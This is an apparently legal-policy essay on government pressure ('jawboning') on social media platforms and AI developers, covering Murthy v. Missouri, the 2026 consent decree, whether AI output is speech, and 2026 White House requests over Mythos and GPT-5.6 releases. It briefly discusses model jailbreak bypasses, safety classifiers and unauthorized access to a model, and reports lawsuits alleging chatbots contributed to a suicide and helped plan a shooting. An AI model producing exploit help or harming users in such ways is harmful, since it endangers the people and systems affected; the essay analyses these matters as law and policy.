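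Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the three dissenters, thought that Hines had standing and that the White House's conduct was "blatantly unconstitutional". He stressed Facebook's reliance on the government, including for Section 230 protection, freedom from a major antitrust suit, and diplomatic help with foreign regulators. After the "killing people" remark, Facebook asked how to "get back to a good place" with the White House, and it tightened its rules within weeks. Alito also quoted Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, on the company's earlier removal of posts about a possible laboratory origin of the virus. Zuckerberg said that companies that compromise their standards under pressure from an administration will "often regret it later". Alito considered it enough that restrictions on people like Hines were a predictable effect of the pressure.

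His account of the pressure is detailed and persuasive, but it is weaker on Hines's own case, because he drew several links between White House demands and the restrictions on her that she had not claimed. Evidence that officials threatened a company does not by itself show that the threat caused a particular deletion.

A model incident would often leave clearer evidence linking a government request to a company's action. If an official calls a developer at noon about one jailbreak and the developer starts blocking a class of questions at three, there is little doubt about who spoke to whom, what they discussed, and which came first. Future harm would be harder to prove, since an emergency call is usually over long before anyone can sue. But Barrett noted that for plaintiffs seeking compensation, the past link would be "the whole ball game".

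### Encouragement without a threat

If the Court had gone further, it would have had to consider how officials can become responsible for a private decision without threatening anybody. The idea of significant encouragement comes from *Blum v. Yaretsky*, a 1982 Supreme Court case. Patients in private New York nursing homes sued because the homes had decided to move them to less intensive care without a proper hearing. The patients argued that the state was responsible for these decisions because it paid for their treatment and heavily regulated the homes.

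The Court disagreed, because private doctors and administrators had made the decisions on medical grounds. It said a state is normally responsible for a private choice only if it has used coercive power or provided such "significant encouragement, either overt or covert", that the law must treat the choice as the state's own. The patients had shown neither, so the Court did not have to decide how much encouragement would make a state responsible.

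Under the Fifth Circuit's test, officials significantly encourage a company's decision if they exercise "active, meaningful control" over it, either by becoming entangled in how the company decides or by helping to carry the decision out. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) thought the court had carefully separated such control from simple persuasion. *Silencing the Administrative State* (Delfino, 2024), a law professor's critique of the ruling, called the court's approach expansive and unprecedented.

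The CDC's position shows why the test worries people. The Fifth Circuit found that the agency coerced nobody. Facebook had worked with it on a list of false vaccine claims to remove, and platforms kept asking for its opinion. The more a company trusts an agency's expertise, the more the agency's answers determine what the company does, and a court applying a test of control can count that reliance against the agency. CAISI also works by giving advice, so it could face the same problem.

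The Ninth Circuit took a narrower view in *O'Handley v. Weber* (2023), the case about the portal through which California election officials reported posts to Twitter. Officials flagged a post in which Rogan O'Handley, a conservative commentator, questioned the state's election results. Twitter put a warning label on the post and later suspended his account. The judges reasoned that a state's encouragement makes a company's decision the state's own only if the state offers rewards large enough to overwhelm the company's judgement. California had neither offered Twitter anything nor threatened it. Twitter was applying its own rules and remained free to refuse the state's requests, even if it usually agreed to them.

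O'Handley also relied on the joint action theory, which treats a private company as a state actor when it works with the government to violate someone's rights. The Ninth Circuit required much closer cooperation than he had alleged. The judges did not see a joint enterprise because officials and Twitter had shared information at arm's length and each had made its own decisions.

The Fifth and Ninth Circuits could easily disagree about a model incident. Suppose a developer adopts a rule that its model will refuse any question CAISI classes as dangerous, and CAISI then supplies a list. In the Ninth Circuit, the developer's free choice of the rule would probably protect the agency. In the Fifth, a user could argue that CAISI was making the decisions. Anthropic and OpenAI are in San Francisco, within the Ninth Circuit, but a dispute could still be heard elsewhere. Missouri and Louisiana sued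 in Louisiana over messages that officials in Washington had sent to companies in California.

In her Knight Institute essay, Daphne Keller explains why a rule limited to coercion would leave users exposed. A company that is indifferent, or eager to please the government, will remove other people's lawful speech without being threatened, and those users lose as much as they would if officials had coerced the company. Keller would still reject claims where a platform independently agrees with the government, and she thinks many jawboning claims are of that kind.

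She admits that agreement is hard to recognise. During the 2010s, platforms removed more and more lawful material about terrorism under pressure from politicians such as the British prime minister Theresa May, and they came to treat the stricter rules as their own. Her argument applies fairly strongly to AI developers, which often want the government as a customer.

Keller also describes an Israeli case that Palestinians brought against a government unit that had asked platforms to take down posts under the platforms' own terms of service. Israel's Supreme Court found too little evidence that the unit had coerced the platforms, or even that the platforms had removed any lawful posts. Nobody had told the affected users that the government was involved, and the unit had not kept records of the removed posts. An American plaintiff who lacked the same information would fail to show traceability.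 Keller therefore wants courts to look harder at contacts that officials hide from the public.

### What the case did to threat sharing

Agencies changed their behaviour before there was a final ruling. The day after Doughty's injunction, the State Department cancelled a regular meeting with Facebook about election preparations and hacking threats, although the injunction allowed officials to warn platforms about malicious cyber activity. In November 2023 Meta, Facebook's parent company, said that in July the federal government had stopped sharing information with it about foreign election interference.

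The FBI also suspended its regular meetings with social media companies. It had started meeting each company about once a quarter after the 2018 midterm elections, and more often before a vote. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General counted 29 meetings with 13 companies in the three months before the 2020 election. The FBI shared intelligence about foreign operations, such as account names and internet addresses, after removing anything that might expose its sources. Each company decided how to respond, and could give the FBI any further findings from its own investigation in response to a court order.

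In 2020 this system helped to expose an Iranian operation. A video that seemed to come from the Proud Boys, an American far-right group, threatened voters. The FBI learned that Iranians had made it and gave a platform technical details to help find it, and the platform took it down. But one company told the FBI that it had done nothing with the information it received, and another removed some of the accounts the FBI had identified but kept others that had not broken its rules. This is evidence that at least some companies felt able to refuse.

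The inspector general's staff began their review in October 2021, before Missouri sued. They found that neither the Justice Department nor the FBI had a specific policy for these exchanges until February 2024. FBI officials described their approach as "actor-driven", meaning they followed foreign agents and did not monitor opinions. But the reviewers found that the FBI had also shared content. On October 13, 2020, it sent six companies ten documents, seven of them about Iranian actors. The material included hashtags those actors might use. Americans can use the same hashtags, so a warning about a theme is riskier than a warning about an account.

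The reviewers saw no apparent First Amendment problem in sharing facts about foreign threats, but they saw a risk in sharing them in a way that a company could reasonably perceive as coercion or significant encouragement to remove someone's speech. Under the FBI's new procedure, staff need specific and credible facts that give them high confidence of a foreign link. A supervisor must approve the disclosure, and it goes through legal review. Every message must explain that the FBI neither requests nor expects any particular action. The procedure also covers follow-up questions from a company, because an informal answer can easily create the impression of pressure that the first message was written to avoid.

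The FBI started sharing information under these rules in February 2024, after the Supreme Court suspended the injunction. It planned to resume regular meetings only after the final ruling in June. The full procedure carried a classification marking, so the inspector general recommended that the department tell the public how it worked. Just Security's *Dept of Justice Promises to Declassify Standard Operating Procedure* described the department's plan to publish a summary, which it did in late July.

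FIRE's *DOJ report* considered the procedure a step in the right direction but doubted that a disclaimer solves everything. A FIRE director compared an FBI flag to a boss asking an employee to stay late. The comparison is fair for an agency that can investigate the recipient, but it does not fit the companies that turned the FBI down.

The meetings stopped despite the exceptions for national security and cyberattacks, and this is the most important fact for AI incidents. Officials who are unsure how a judge will later classify a conversation may avoid it. Losing a quarterly meeting about election interference does some damage, but similar hesitation while a model is inside somebody's network could delay a warning beyond the hours in which it would help.

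### The Missouri decree

After *Murthy*, the case went back to Doughty, who let the plaintiffs look for better evidence of standing. On January 20, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14149, "Restoring Freedom of Speech and Ending Federal Censorship". In it, he accused the previous administration of "exerting substantial coercive pressure" on social media companies and told the attorney general to investigate. The order also prohibits officials at every federal agency from using government resources to unconstitutionally abridge Americans' speech, but the Constitution already forbade that, and the order gives nobody a right to sue.

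The government now largely agreed with the people suing it. Two of the doctors had left the case to join the administration, one of them, Jay Bhattacharya, as director of the National Institutes of Health. On March 23, 2026, the parties signed a consent decree, a settlement that a court approves and can enforce. Doughty also signed it, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)*.

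Paragraph 23 of the *Consent Decree* from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana contains the main prohibition. It binds the Surgeon General, the CDC and CISA, along with their employees and agents. They may not threaten social media companies with legal, regulatory or economic punishment to make them remove or reduce protected speech, unless the Constitution, a statute, a regulation or a court order authorises the action. They also may not "unilaterally direct or veto" a company's moderation decisions. This second ban resembles the Fifth Circuit's idea of control but is much narrower, and the decree drops the phrase "significantly encourage".

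Under paragraph 24, the agencies may give companies information that the companies "are free to use as they wish". They may also say, publicly or privately, that a post is false or contrary to the administration's views, as long as they do not attach a threat. Paragraph 25 limits the decree to Facebook, Instagram, X, LinkedIn and YouTube. Paragraph 26 limits it further to the plaintiffs' own posts, which for the two states means only posts by officials and agencies acting in their official capacity. The plaintiffs must give the agencies a list of their accounts.

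Paragraph 18 preserves the government's authority to investigate and prosecute crimes and threats to national security. It gives officials no new power.

The decree lasts ten years, but its enforcement is weak. Only the parties can enforce it, and under paragraph 29 they must first give the agency at least 15 business days to investigate and fix the problem. If the agency doesn't fix it, paragraph 28 allows the judge to order the agency to withdraw the offending statement and to declare it void. These remedies would do little in an emergency that lasts a weekend. Under paragraph 17, the settlement is not an admission about the facts or the law, except where explicitly stated.

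| | July 2023 injunction | Fifth Circuit's version | March 2026 decree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had to obey | White House, Surgeon General, CDC, FBI, CISA, State Department and others | White House, Surgeon General, CDC, FBI, CISA | Surgeon General, CDC, CISA |
| Forbidden conduct | Urging, encouraging, pressuring or inducing removal | Coercing or significantly encouraging removal | Threatening punishment; unilaterally directing or vetoing decisions |
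| Protected speech | Any user's posts | Any user's posts | The plaintiffs' posts on five platforms |
| Outcome | Fifth Circuit narrowed it | Supreme Court reversed it | Runs for ten years |

The last column does not include the White House or the FBI, two of the three bodies that the Fifth Circuit thought had probably coerced the platforms.

### Two related settlements and a dispute over their meaning

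In April 2026 the State Department settled, by consent decree, a lawsuit brought by Texas and two conservative outlets, The Daily Wire and The Federalist. The plaintiffs argued that the department had supported NewsGuard and the Global Disinformation Index, which rated the outlets as unreliable and so caused them to lose advertising. DiResta (2026), in *What the Murthy v. Missouri and Daily Wire Consent Decrees Do—and Don’t—Establish*, explains that the decree covers technology as well as conversations. Until January 31, 2036, the department may not fund, promote or use tools intended to suppress or "fact-check" Americans' protected speech. It may still develop tools against foreign threats.

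In May the Justice Department (2026) announced that it had settled with Alex Berenson, a writer who claimed that the Biden administration had induced Twitter to suppress his posts. No court made a final finding of unlawful pressure in either case.

The plaintiffs and the current administration treat the settlements as proof of censorship. In 2023 the Missouri Attorney General's Office called the contacts the "biggest violation of the First Amendment in our nation's history". When Missouri announced the decree, its attorney general claimed that it acknowledges censorship by the Biden administration. Pam Bondi, then the US attorney general, said much the same in a statement from the Justice Department (2026). The plaintiffs can fairly point out that two courts had found their claims likely to succeed, and that *Murthy* did not reject those claims on the merits.

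DiResta, a Georgetown researcher who had earlier worked on a project that reported false election posts to platforms, argues that the parties to the settlement wanted the same thing. A defendant normally accepts restrictions because it fears losing, but she says the government had a political reason to endorse the plaintiffs' story, and the decree only repeats their allegations. Her reading of the decree's text is correct, and paragraph 17 supports it.

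She goes too far, however, in suggesting that the decree lets the agencies do what they had done before. Her reading fits CISA's forwarded reports and the CDC's fact checks well enough. But the Supreme Court never decided whether anyone had made threats, and the decree doesn't cover the White House officials whose messages looked most like threats.

### What the decree means for officials who deal with AI companies

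The Missouri decree covers only the plaintiffs' posts on the listed platforms. It does not protect any company's AI models or their output, including those of Meta and Google, which own platforms on the list. It also does not bind CAISI, the Commerce Department or the NSA.

The decree still matters to officials, partly because CISA is likely to be among the first agencies to call a developer whose model has entered a real network. CISA had to notify all its employees of the terms within 30 days of the court's approval, so they now have a short official statement of what they may do with social media companies. A cautious lawyer at the agency would probably apply it to AI developers too. It allows employees to describe the threat and even tell the company it is wrong, but they must leave the decision with the company unless they have legal authority to take it away.

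An AI developer could also quote the decree in court to show what the government itself accepts about informal threats. Paragraph 22 states as a general principle that the government may not use formal or informal threats of punishment to make social media companies suppress protected speech, except as the law authorises. The *Washington Post*'s editorial board, which the First Amendment Encyclopedia quotes, praised the decree as something "future litigants can throw back in the government's face". The developer could not sue to enforce paragraph 22, because paragraph 14 allows only the parties to enforce the decree.

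## When a request about a model is a request about speech

The rules against jawboning protect only speech. Judges easily recognised paperback novels and Facebook posts as speech. AI models are harder to classify because the same model can write an essay, explain a flaw in a program and send the commands that exploit it.

### The developer as editor

Developers who want First Amendment protection for their models rely mainly on *Moody v. NetChoice*, in which the U.S. Supreme Court (2024) considered Florida and Texas laws on content moderation. Texas had barred large platforms from removing or demoting posts because of their viewpoint. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered, but it explained why Texas would probably lose on the law's application to Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage. Earlier cases had protected a newspaper's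 choice of what to print and a parade organiser's choice of who marches. The Court reasoned that a platform makes the same kind of choice when it applies its own standards to other people's posts, even if it accepts nearly all of them.

A developer does something similar when it decides what its model will discuss and trains it accordingly. Corbin Barthold, a lawyer at NetChoice, the trade group that brought the case, made this argument at a congressional panel hosted by NetCaucus (2026). He said developers make expressive choices even about a model's sense of humour and how firmly it contradicts a user. If he is right, an official who forces a developer to make its model refuse more questions is overriding an editorial decision.

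The comparison has limits. The majority in *Moody* did not address feeds that only give users whatever they seem to want. Tom McBrien of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, therefore argued in *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class* (2024) that the Court had protected only the enforcement of a platform's content rules. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that if people decide to remove posts that support a certain candidate, an algorithm that finds those posts carries out their choice. But she was unsure whether any human makes an expressive choice when people tell an AI tool to remove whatever is "hateful" and leave it to determine what that means.

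By her reasoning, a developer has a good claim for a rule it wrote and trained into the model, such as a refusal to help build weapons, and a weaker claim for an answer that nobody at the company foresaw. In August 2026, a federal court in San Jose made a different distinction in a case against several large technology companies. It treated blocking speech as protected and recommending speech as unprotected. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) strongly criticised that distinction. If other judges applied it to AI models, a model's refusals would get more protection than its answers.

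### The user as reader

Barthold deliberately lists the developer's rights last and starts with the user, who has a right to receive information whether or not its source has any rights. An American has a right to read Aristotle, for example, even though a Greek who died more than 2,000 years ago has no First Amendment rights. Users also have a right to the tools of speech, so a state can't silence a newspaper by taxing its ink and paper. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy & Technology agreed on the same panel that robots have no rights and that the speech interests belong particularly to users. The digital rights group EFF adds that a chatbot's output often reflects the user's own instructions.

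The opposing view is that a model's output is not speech. TLPC, a University of Colorado law clinic, argued in a court brief that language models generate text by statistical methods, without human intent or expressive purpose. It compared this with copyright law, which does not protect work that no human created. This is a good argument against treating the model as a speaker, but it does not address readers, who can learn from a text regardless of what produced it. The clinic's more serious concern is practical, that courts and legislatures might be unable to deal with harms peculiar to these models if all output were protected.

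EFF replies that the First Amendment allows regulation tailored to a harm. An advocate quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* warned that if output had no protection, the government could order chatbots to recognise only two genders. EPIC's Megan Iorio said at the panel that some of what developers do is expressive and much of it is not, so courts will have to separate the two.

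The reader's claim is probably the stronger of the two in a model incident. In *Murthy*, the Supreme Court rejected a general right to sue over the removal of other people's posts. But if an official's threat causes a model to refuse a user's question, that user has personally been denied an answer.

### Code that people read and code that runs

Some AI output is computer code, and courts first had to decide in encryption disputes whether code is speech. In the 1990s the government told Daniel Bernstein, a Berkeley graduate student, that he needed an export licence to publish the source code of an encryption program he had written. In 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel ruled for him in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, because programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another and the licensing rules gave officials too much discretion. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear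 the case, the government relaxed its rules, and the case ended without a final appellate decision on the question.

*Junger v. Daley* (2000) is therefore the safer precedent. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website. The Sixth Circuit agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, but it said the government could regulate what code does under a less demanding test and that national security could outweigh the right to publish.

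*Bernstein* and *Junger* both concerned code that a person can read. The *Bernstein* panel expressed no view on object code, the version a machine runs. A model's weights are more like object code, since nobody reads billions of numbers for their meaning. A researcher who publishes weights so that others can study them has a reasonable speech claim, but a company that only sells access to a model can't rely on either case nearly as easily.

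An exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw, falls between speech and conduct because a security engineer may read it to understand the flaw and a criminal may run it. When a model runs the exploit against somebody's computer, little of that act is expression. The model's commands are text, but so are the commands a human hacker types. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit interpreted the federal hacking law to mean that a person, not the AI agent, does the "accessing", Techdirt reported. The ruling was not about the First Amendment, but it treats what an agent does to a computer as somebody's conduct. An official who demands that a developer stop a model from attacking a hospital is trying to stop conduct.

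### What judges have said about AI output

The best-known ruling came from a lawsuit over the death of a 14-year-old boy in Florida. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleged that he had become addicted to a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to fictional characters, and that it contributed to his suicide. The company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that its users had a right to receive the chatbot's words.

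In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* to proceed. She accepted that the company could assert its users' rights, but said she was "not prepared" to hold that the app's output was speech "at this stage". In her view, the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech. She also treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed.

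Supporters and critics disagree about how much the judge decided. Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group that welcomed the ruling, reads it as holding that the output is not protected speech, but the order left that question open. Law professor Eric Goldman attacked the judge's reasoning in his blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*. He thinks words strung together are the definition of speech, and that the only real question is who the speaker is. He also objects that nobody can discuss a defect in a chatbot app without discussing what the chatbot says. FIRE, in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), called AI a pervasive tool for communicating and finding information, and said that whether the First Amendment protects its output has profound implications for free speech.

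No appeals court reviewed the ruling. Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed in principle to settle, Nolan reported in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026). They also settled four similar cases, according to ABC 17 News. The law firm Davis+Gilbert, in *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment*, contrasts *Garcia* with a Georgia state court ruling that suggested chatbot output could be expressive speech.

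Later cases have not settled the matter. In July 2026 xAI, the developer of the Grok models, challenged a Minnesota law against tools that let users create realistic fake nude images of identifiable people. In September Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). On October 2 the Eighth Circuit put the law on hold while xAI appeals (MPR News, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*, 2026). Its one-sentence order gave no reasons (Bot Mutiny, *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals*, 2026).

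A federal court in Florida may have to decide whether the First Amendment protects OpenAI from a widow's lawsuit. She claims that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed her husband. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* describes her argument that the First Amendment does not protect the company.

Officials and developers therefore can't assume they know whether a model's output is protected. It is safer for an official to treat an answer written for a person as speech.

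### How hard a court would look

When a law burdens speech, judges first ask whether it is content-based, meaning that it applies because of the topic or message, as a ban on discussing vaccines does. A content-based law faces strict scrutiny, which means the government must prove that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. A content-neutral law, such as a limit on noise, restricts speech for some other reason. It faces intermediate scrutiny, which means it must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and must not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

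Judges designed these tests for laws and formal orders, so a request that a company is free to refuse does not have to pass them. The tests still matter to an official who is tempted to threaten a company, because they limit what the government can compel openly, and Lakier reads *Vullo* as forbidding officials to get around those limits with threats. Passing the tests does not give an official a power that no statute grants.

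The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) is the best guide to how judges would treat a national security claim. Congress had required TikTok's Chinese parent company, ByteDance, to sell the app or stop operating it in the United States. The Court assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied, and upheld the law under intermediate scrutiny. It considered the law content-neutral because Congress wanted to keep China from collecting data on 170 million American users, and because TikTok could not have avoided the law by carrying different videos.

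TikTok argued that China was unlikely to demand the data. The justices replied that the government could act on a reasonable inference about a threat that had not yet occurred, and they gave the government's "informed judgment" substantial respect. They did not require it to choose the least restrictive solution. This reasoning would help an agency that wants to contain a dangerous model before anyone is hurt.

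The government's second reason was that China might secretly manipulate what users saw, which looked much more like an objection to content. The Court avoided ruling on it by finding that Congress would have passed the law over data collection alone. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote more bluntly, "One man's 'covert content manipulation' is another's 'editorial discretion.'" An official who wants a model restricted partly because it is dangerous and partly because of its politics could not count on a court to avoid the speech question in the same way.

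Officials should be careful about applying *TikTok* to an American developer. The Court stressed the "inherent narrowness" of its decision, which depended on a foreign adversary's control of the platform. Congress had also passed a law, and the executive branch had spent years negotiating with the company, whereas an official on the first night of an incident may have only one unverified report. Judges would probably defer to an agency's technical findings about a model, but they would have less reason to defer to an unsupported statement that the model threatens national security.

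### Seven things officials might ask for

The table shows how courts would probably treat seven demands if officials made them mandatory. The last column is a prediction based mostly on cases about other media.

| Demand | Whose speech | Strength of the claim | Probable scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a bypass | Users; to a small extent the developer | Weak | Intermediate at most |
| Block a category of answers | Users and the developer | Strong for ideas and general knowledge; weak for help with a specific crime | Strict, unless the answers are unprotected |
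| Suspend a model | All its users and the developer | Moderate | Intermediate; strict if officials object to what it says |
| Limit its customers | Excluded users; to some extent the developer | Moderate inside the United States; very weak for foreigners abroad | Intermediate; strict if officials select by opinion |
| Close a user's account | That user | Weak after an attack; strong if the reason is an opinion | Little or none after an attack; strict for an opinion |
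| Delay a research paper | The authors and their readers | Very strong | The heavy presumption against prior restraints |
| Change a public statement | The company | Very strong | Strict; milder for some factual disclosures |

A request to fix a bypass is the easiest to defend because the developer has usually already decided that its model should not give the answers the bypass produces. The official is asking the developer to enforce its own rule, so the editorial-judgment argument from *Moody* mostly does not apply. The person who found the bypass may want those answers but has no constitutional right to make a private company's model provide them.

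A request to block a category of answers, such as explanations of how to find software flaws, is content-based on its face because the category is defined by subject. The government's best precedent is *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving designated terrorist groups training and expert advice, even about peaceful methods. The Court deferred to the government's view of the danger. But that law concerned help given to particular groups and left people free to speak independently, whereas a block on a public model affects everyone who asks. Officials would have a stronger case for blocking help with a specific crime, which the First Amendment generally does not protect, than for blocking material found in any security textbook.

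Suspending a model affects far more speech, but the reason for it may have nothing to do with speech. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court allowed New York to close an adult bookshop because of prostitution on the premises. The closure did not require First Amendment scrutiny, because the state was punishing non-expressive conduct. Suspending a model because it is breaking into hospital computer systems is similar, but suspending one because it might explain something dangerous to a reader, or because its answers annoy a minister or a senator, is a response to speech. Even a neutral suspension becomes harder to justify once a working repair exists, because it then burdens lawful users for little benefit.

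Whether the government can lawfully demand limits on a model's customers depends on who loses access. The Court noted in *TikTok* that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, but foreigners living in the United States generally do. Officials could ask a developer to restrict a powerful hacking model to customers who pass a security check, but they could not have it exclude customers who criticise the government.

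Closing one attacker's account restricts less speech than any change to the model. The official should still specify the conduct and the account. In *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), the Supreme Court struck down a law that barred registered sex offenders from social media, because it cut them off from so much lawful speech. An order barring someone from every AI model could raise the same objection, even if that person had misused one.

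A research paper is speech under any legal theory, even if a model helped write it. Courts almost never let the government stop publication in advance. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. In 1979 a federal judge did stop *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article on the design of the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere. Security researchers often agree to hold back details until a vendor has repaired a flaw, and an official may ask them to do the same. If the official hints at a penalty, the request starts to resemble the Rhode Island book lists. Working exploit code in an appendix is somewhat easier to restrict than the prose because of its function.

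An official may want a company to change its public account of an incident. The official can point out errors or publish a different account. But companies, like people, have a right to decide what not to say, so an official who forces a change is likely to lose in court. Courts apply a milder test to some laws that require factual disclosures in advertising, though the disclosures must not be unduly burdensome. That test would not help an official who wanted a company to delete criticism of an agency.

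### A ranking of presidents and a security flaw

In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta to complain that their chatbots had put Donald Trump last when asked to rank the five most recent presidents on antisemitism. In the letters, which Platformer quotes in *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump*, he demanded documents on how the companies suppressed or down-ranked material to produce a "deliberately curated response". He suggested that the answers might break the state's consumer protection law.

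This is about as clear as a case of official pressure over viewpoint gets, because Bailey could investigate the companies, singled out one political opinion, and mentioned a law they might have broken. Lakier told Platformer that Bailey's authority to enforce consumer law did not allow him to threaten an investigation to change how a product ranks the president. Ranking presidents requires political judgement about how to weigh the facts, but Bailey presented the ranking as a factual error, citing Trump's decision to move the US embassy to Jerusalem, among other things. He had also represented Missouri in *Murthy*, where the state objected to much the same kind of pressure.

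Suppose an official tells the same four companies that a bypass is making their models write working attacks on hospital software, and asks them to close it. Engineers can test whether the bypass still works. The developers can agree without adopting anyone's political opinions, and users can still argue about hospitals, software or the official. In Missouri, by contrast, the requested change would have been a more flattering answer about Trump. Even if courts decided that a chatbot's output isn't its developer's speech, Bailey would still have been trying to control which political opinions readers could receive.

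Bailey did not sue, according to FIRE's *Why we shouldn't let the government hit mute on AI speech*, but the letters may still have had an effect. Evelyn Douek of Stanford Law School told Platformer that the formal rule matters little if companies have political reasons to appease an official. FIRE proposes a federal law requiring officials to disclose their communications with such companies about content moderation, which would at least let users discover the pressure.

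### When the repair blocks lawful research

The hardest case falls between a request about a political ranking and a request for a repair with no side effects. A developer adds a classifier to close a cyber bypass, but it also stops engineers from checking their own software, as happened to some extent with Fable 5. This can happen because an engineer looking for a flaw to fix may type exactly what an attacker would.

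Even an accurate classifier can block a lot of lawful work, because attackers are rare. Suppose a model receives a million coding requests a day and 100 of them use the bypass. A classifier that catches 99 of those and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest will block about 5,000 harmless requests, or roughly 50 for every attack it stops. Some of those users will rephrase their question, and others may be trying to fix the flaw that worries the government.

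If an official compelled this repair, the two sides would disagree about the level of scrutiny. The government would rely on *Junger* to argue that it wanted to stop break-ins, not to suppress any idea. The engineer would answer that the classifier reads requests and blocks them by subject. Both descriptions are accurate, so a judge would probably look closely at what the official demanded. An order to stop this technique from producing working exploits has a fair chance of receiving intermediate scrutiny, while an order to stop answering questions about memory flaws would probably face strict scrutiny.

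Under intermediate scrutiny, the government does not have to choose the least restrictive fix, but it can't ignore obvious alternatives. In *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that kept people away from the entrances of abortion clinics, partly because the state had not seriously tried narrower measures that other places used. A developer could narrow the classifier, exempt vetted researchers, or give blocked users a quick way to appeal. An official who rejected all of these without a reason would have trouble showing that the extra blocking was necessary.

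The government is responsible for the extra blocking only if an official caused it. If CAISI reports the technique and the developer picks a crude filter because it is the quickest to install, the engineer has lost access through a private decision. That changes if officials threaten the company, and under the Fifth Circuit's broader test it might change if they only take control of the filter's settings. Officials can avoid much of this risk by describing the attack they want stopped and leaving the choice of filter to the developer. They should also say that they are not asking it to block defensive research.

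## Government requests about model releases in 2026

During 2026 federal officials made some requests of AI companies that were broader than closing a single bypass, such as keeping a new model from most of its customers or stopping a line of research. The public record shows no legal order behind three of these contacts: with Anthropic in April, with OpenAI in June, and with both companies before their December announcement that they had found weaknesses in widely used cryptography. Much of that record comes from anonymous sources, and the officials' own messages remain private.

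### The plan to widen access to Mythos

In early April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an older model related to Mythos 5. In testing, the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for general release and instead shared it with about 50 organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, to help them find weaknesses in their own systems. Anthropic then proposed adding about 70 more.

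In late April the White House told Anthropic that it opposed the expansion, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Officials worried about misuse and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve 120 organisations without slowing the government's own use of the model, which the NSA was already running. The *Wall Street Journal* broke the story, citing unnamed sources. An administration official then spoke anonymously to Bloomberg, and Anthropic declined to comment.

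The security worry had some basis. On the day Anthropic announced the limited release, a small group from a private online forum gained access to Mythos without permission, and every added organisation brings more accounts that someone could steal. But 70 more organisations would have had a chance to repair their systems before attackers got similar tools, so a sensible security official could have supported or opposed adding them.

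The concern about computing power is different because the government was a customer worried about its own service. A customer can ask for reserved capacity, which need not exclude others as long as the supplier can find more. A judge might ask why officials opposed the whole expansion instead.

Anthropic also had much to gain or lose from the government's goodwill. The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* reports that in February President Trump told agencies to "immediately cease" using the company's technology after the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, and that Anthropic was fighting those measures in court. By late April relations had improved. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had met senior officials at the White House, and the administration was drafting an executive action to let agencies use the company's models again. The objection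 reported by The Next Web had no legal force of its own, although the outlet described Anthropic as "blocked" from expanding access.

### The staged release of GPT-5.6

On June 24, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the company would release its next model, GPT-5.6, first to a small group of partners because the federal government had asked it to. According to The Information, he wrote in a memo the next day that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period". He hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later.

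The request came from two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. Neither office can penalise a developer. But on the day Altman spoke to his staff, he also discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure all relevant parts of government had tested and approved it. A source told Axios that the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability.

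When OpenAI launched the GPT‑5.6 preview on June 26, it confirmed in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it was starting with a limited group at the government's request. It added that this kind of government process should not become the "long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from users, developers, cyber defenders and others. About 20 partners got access, according to a Bloomberg figure cited in The Stack's *OpenAI releases our strongest model yet*.

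It is less clear what officials did with the partners' names. Altman's memo described the government as approving customers, but OpenAI wrote publicly only that it had "shared" their participation with the government. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, reported that customers needed government clearance, but also that OpenAI described the process as sharing names and getting feedback. That feedback could have been a veto or a comment that OpenAI was free to ignore. None of these accounts mentions officials rejecting a customer.

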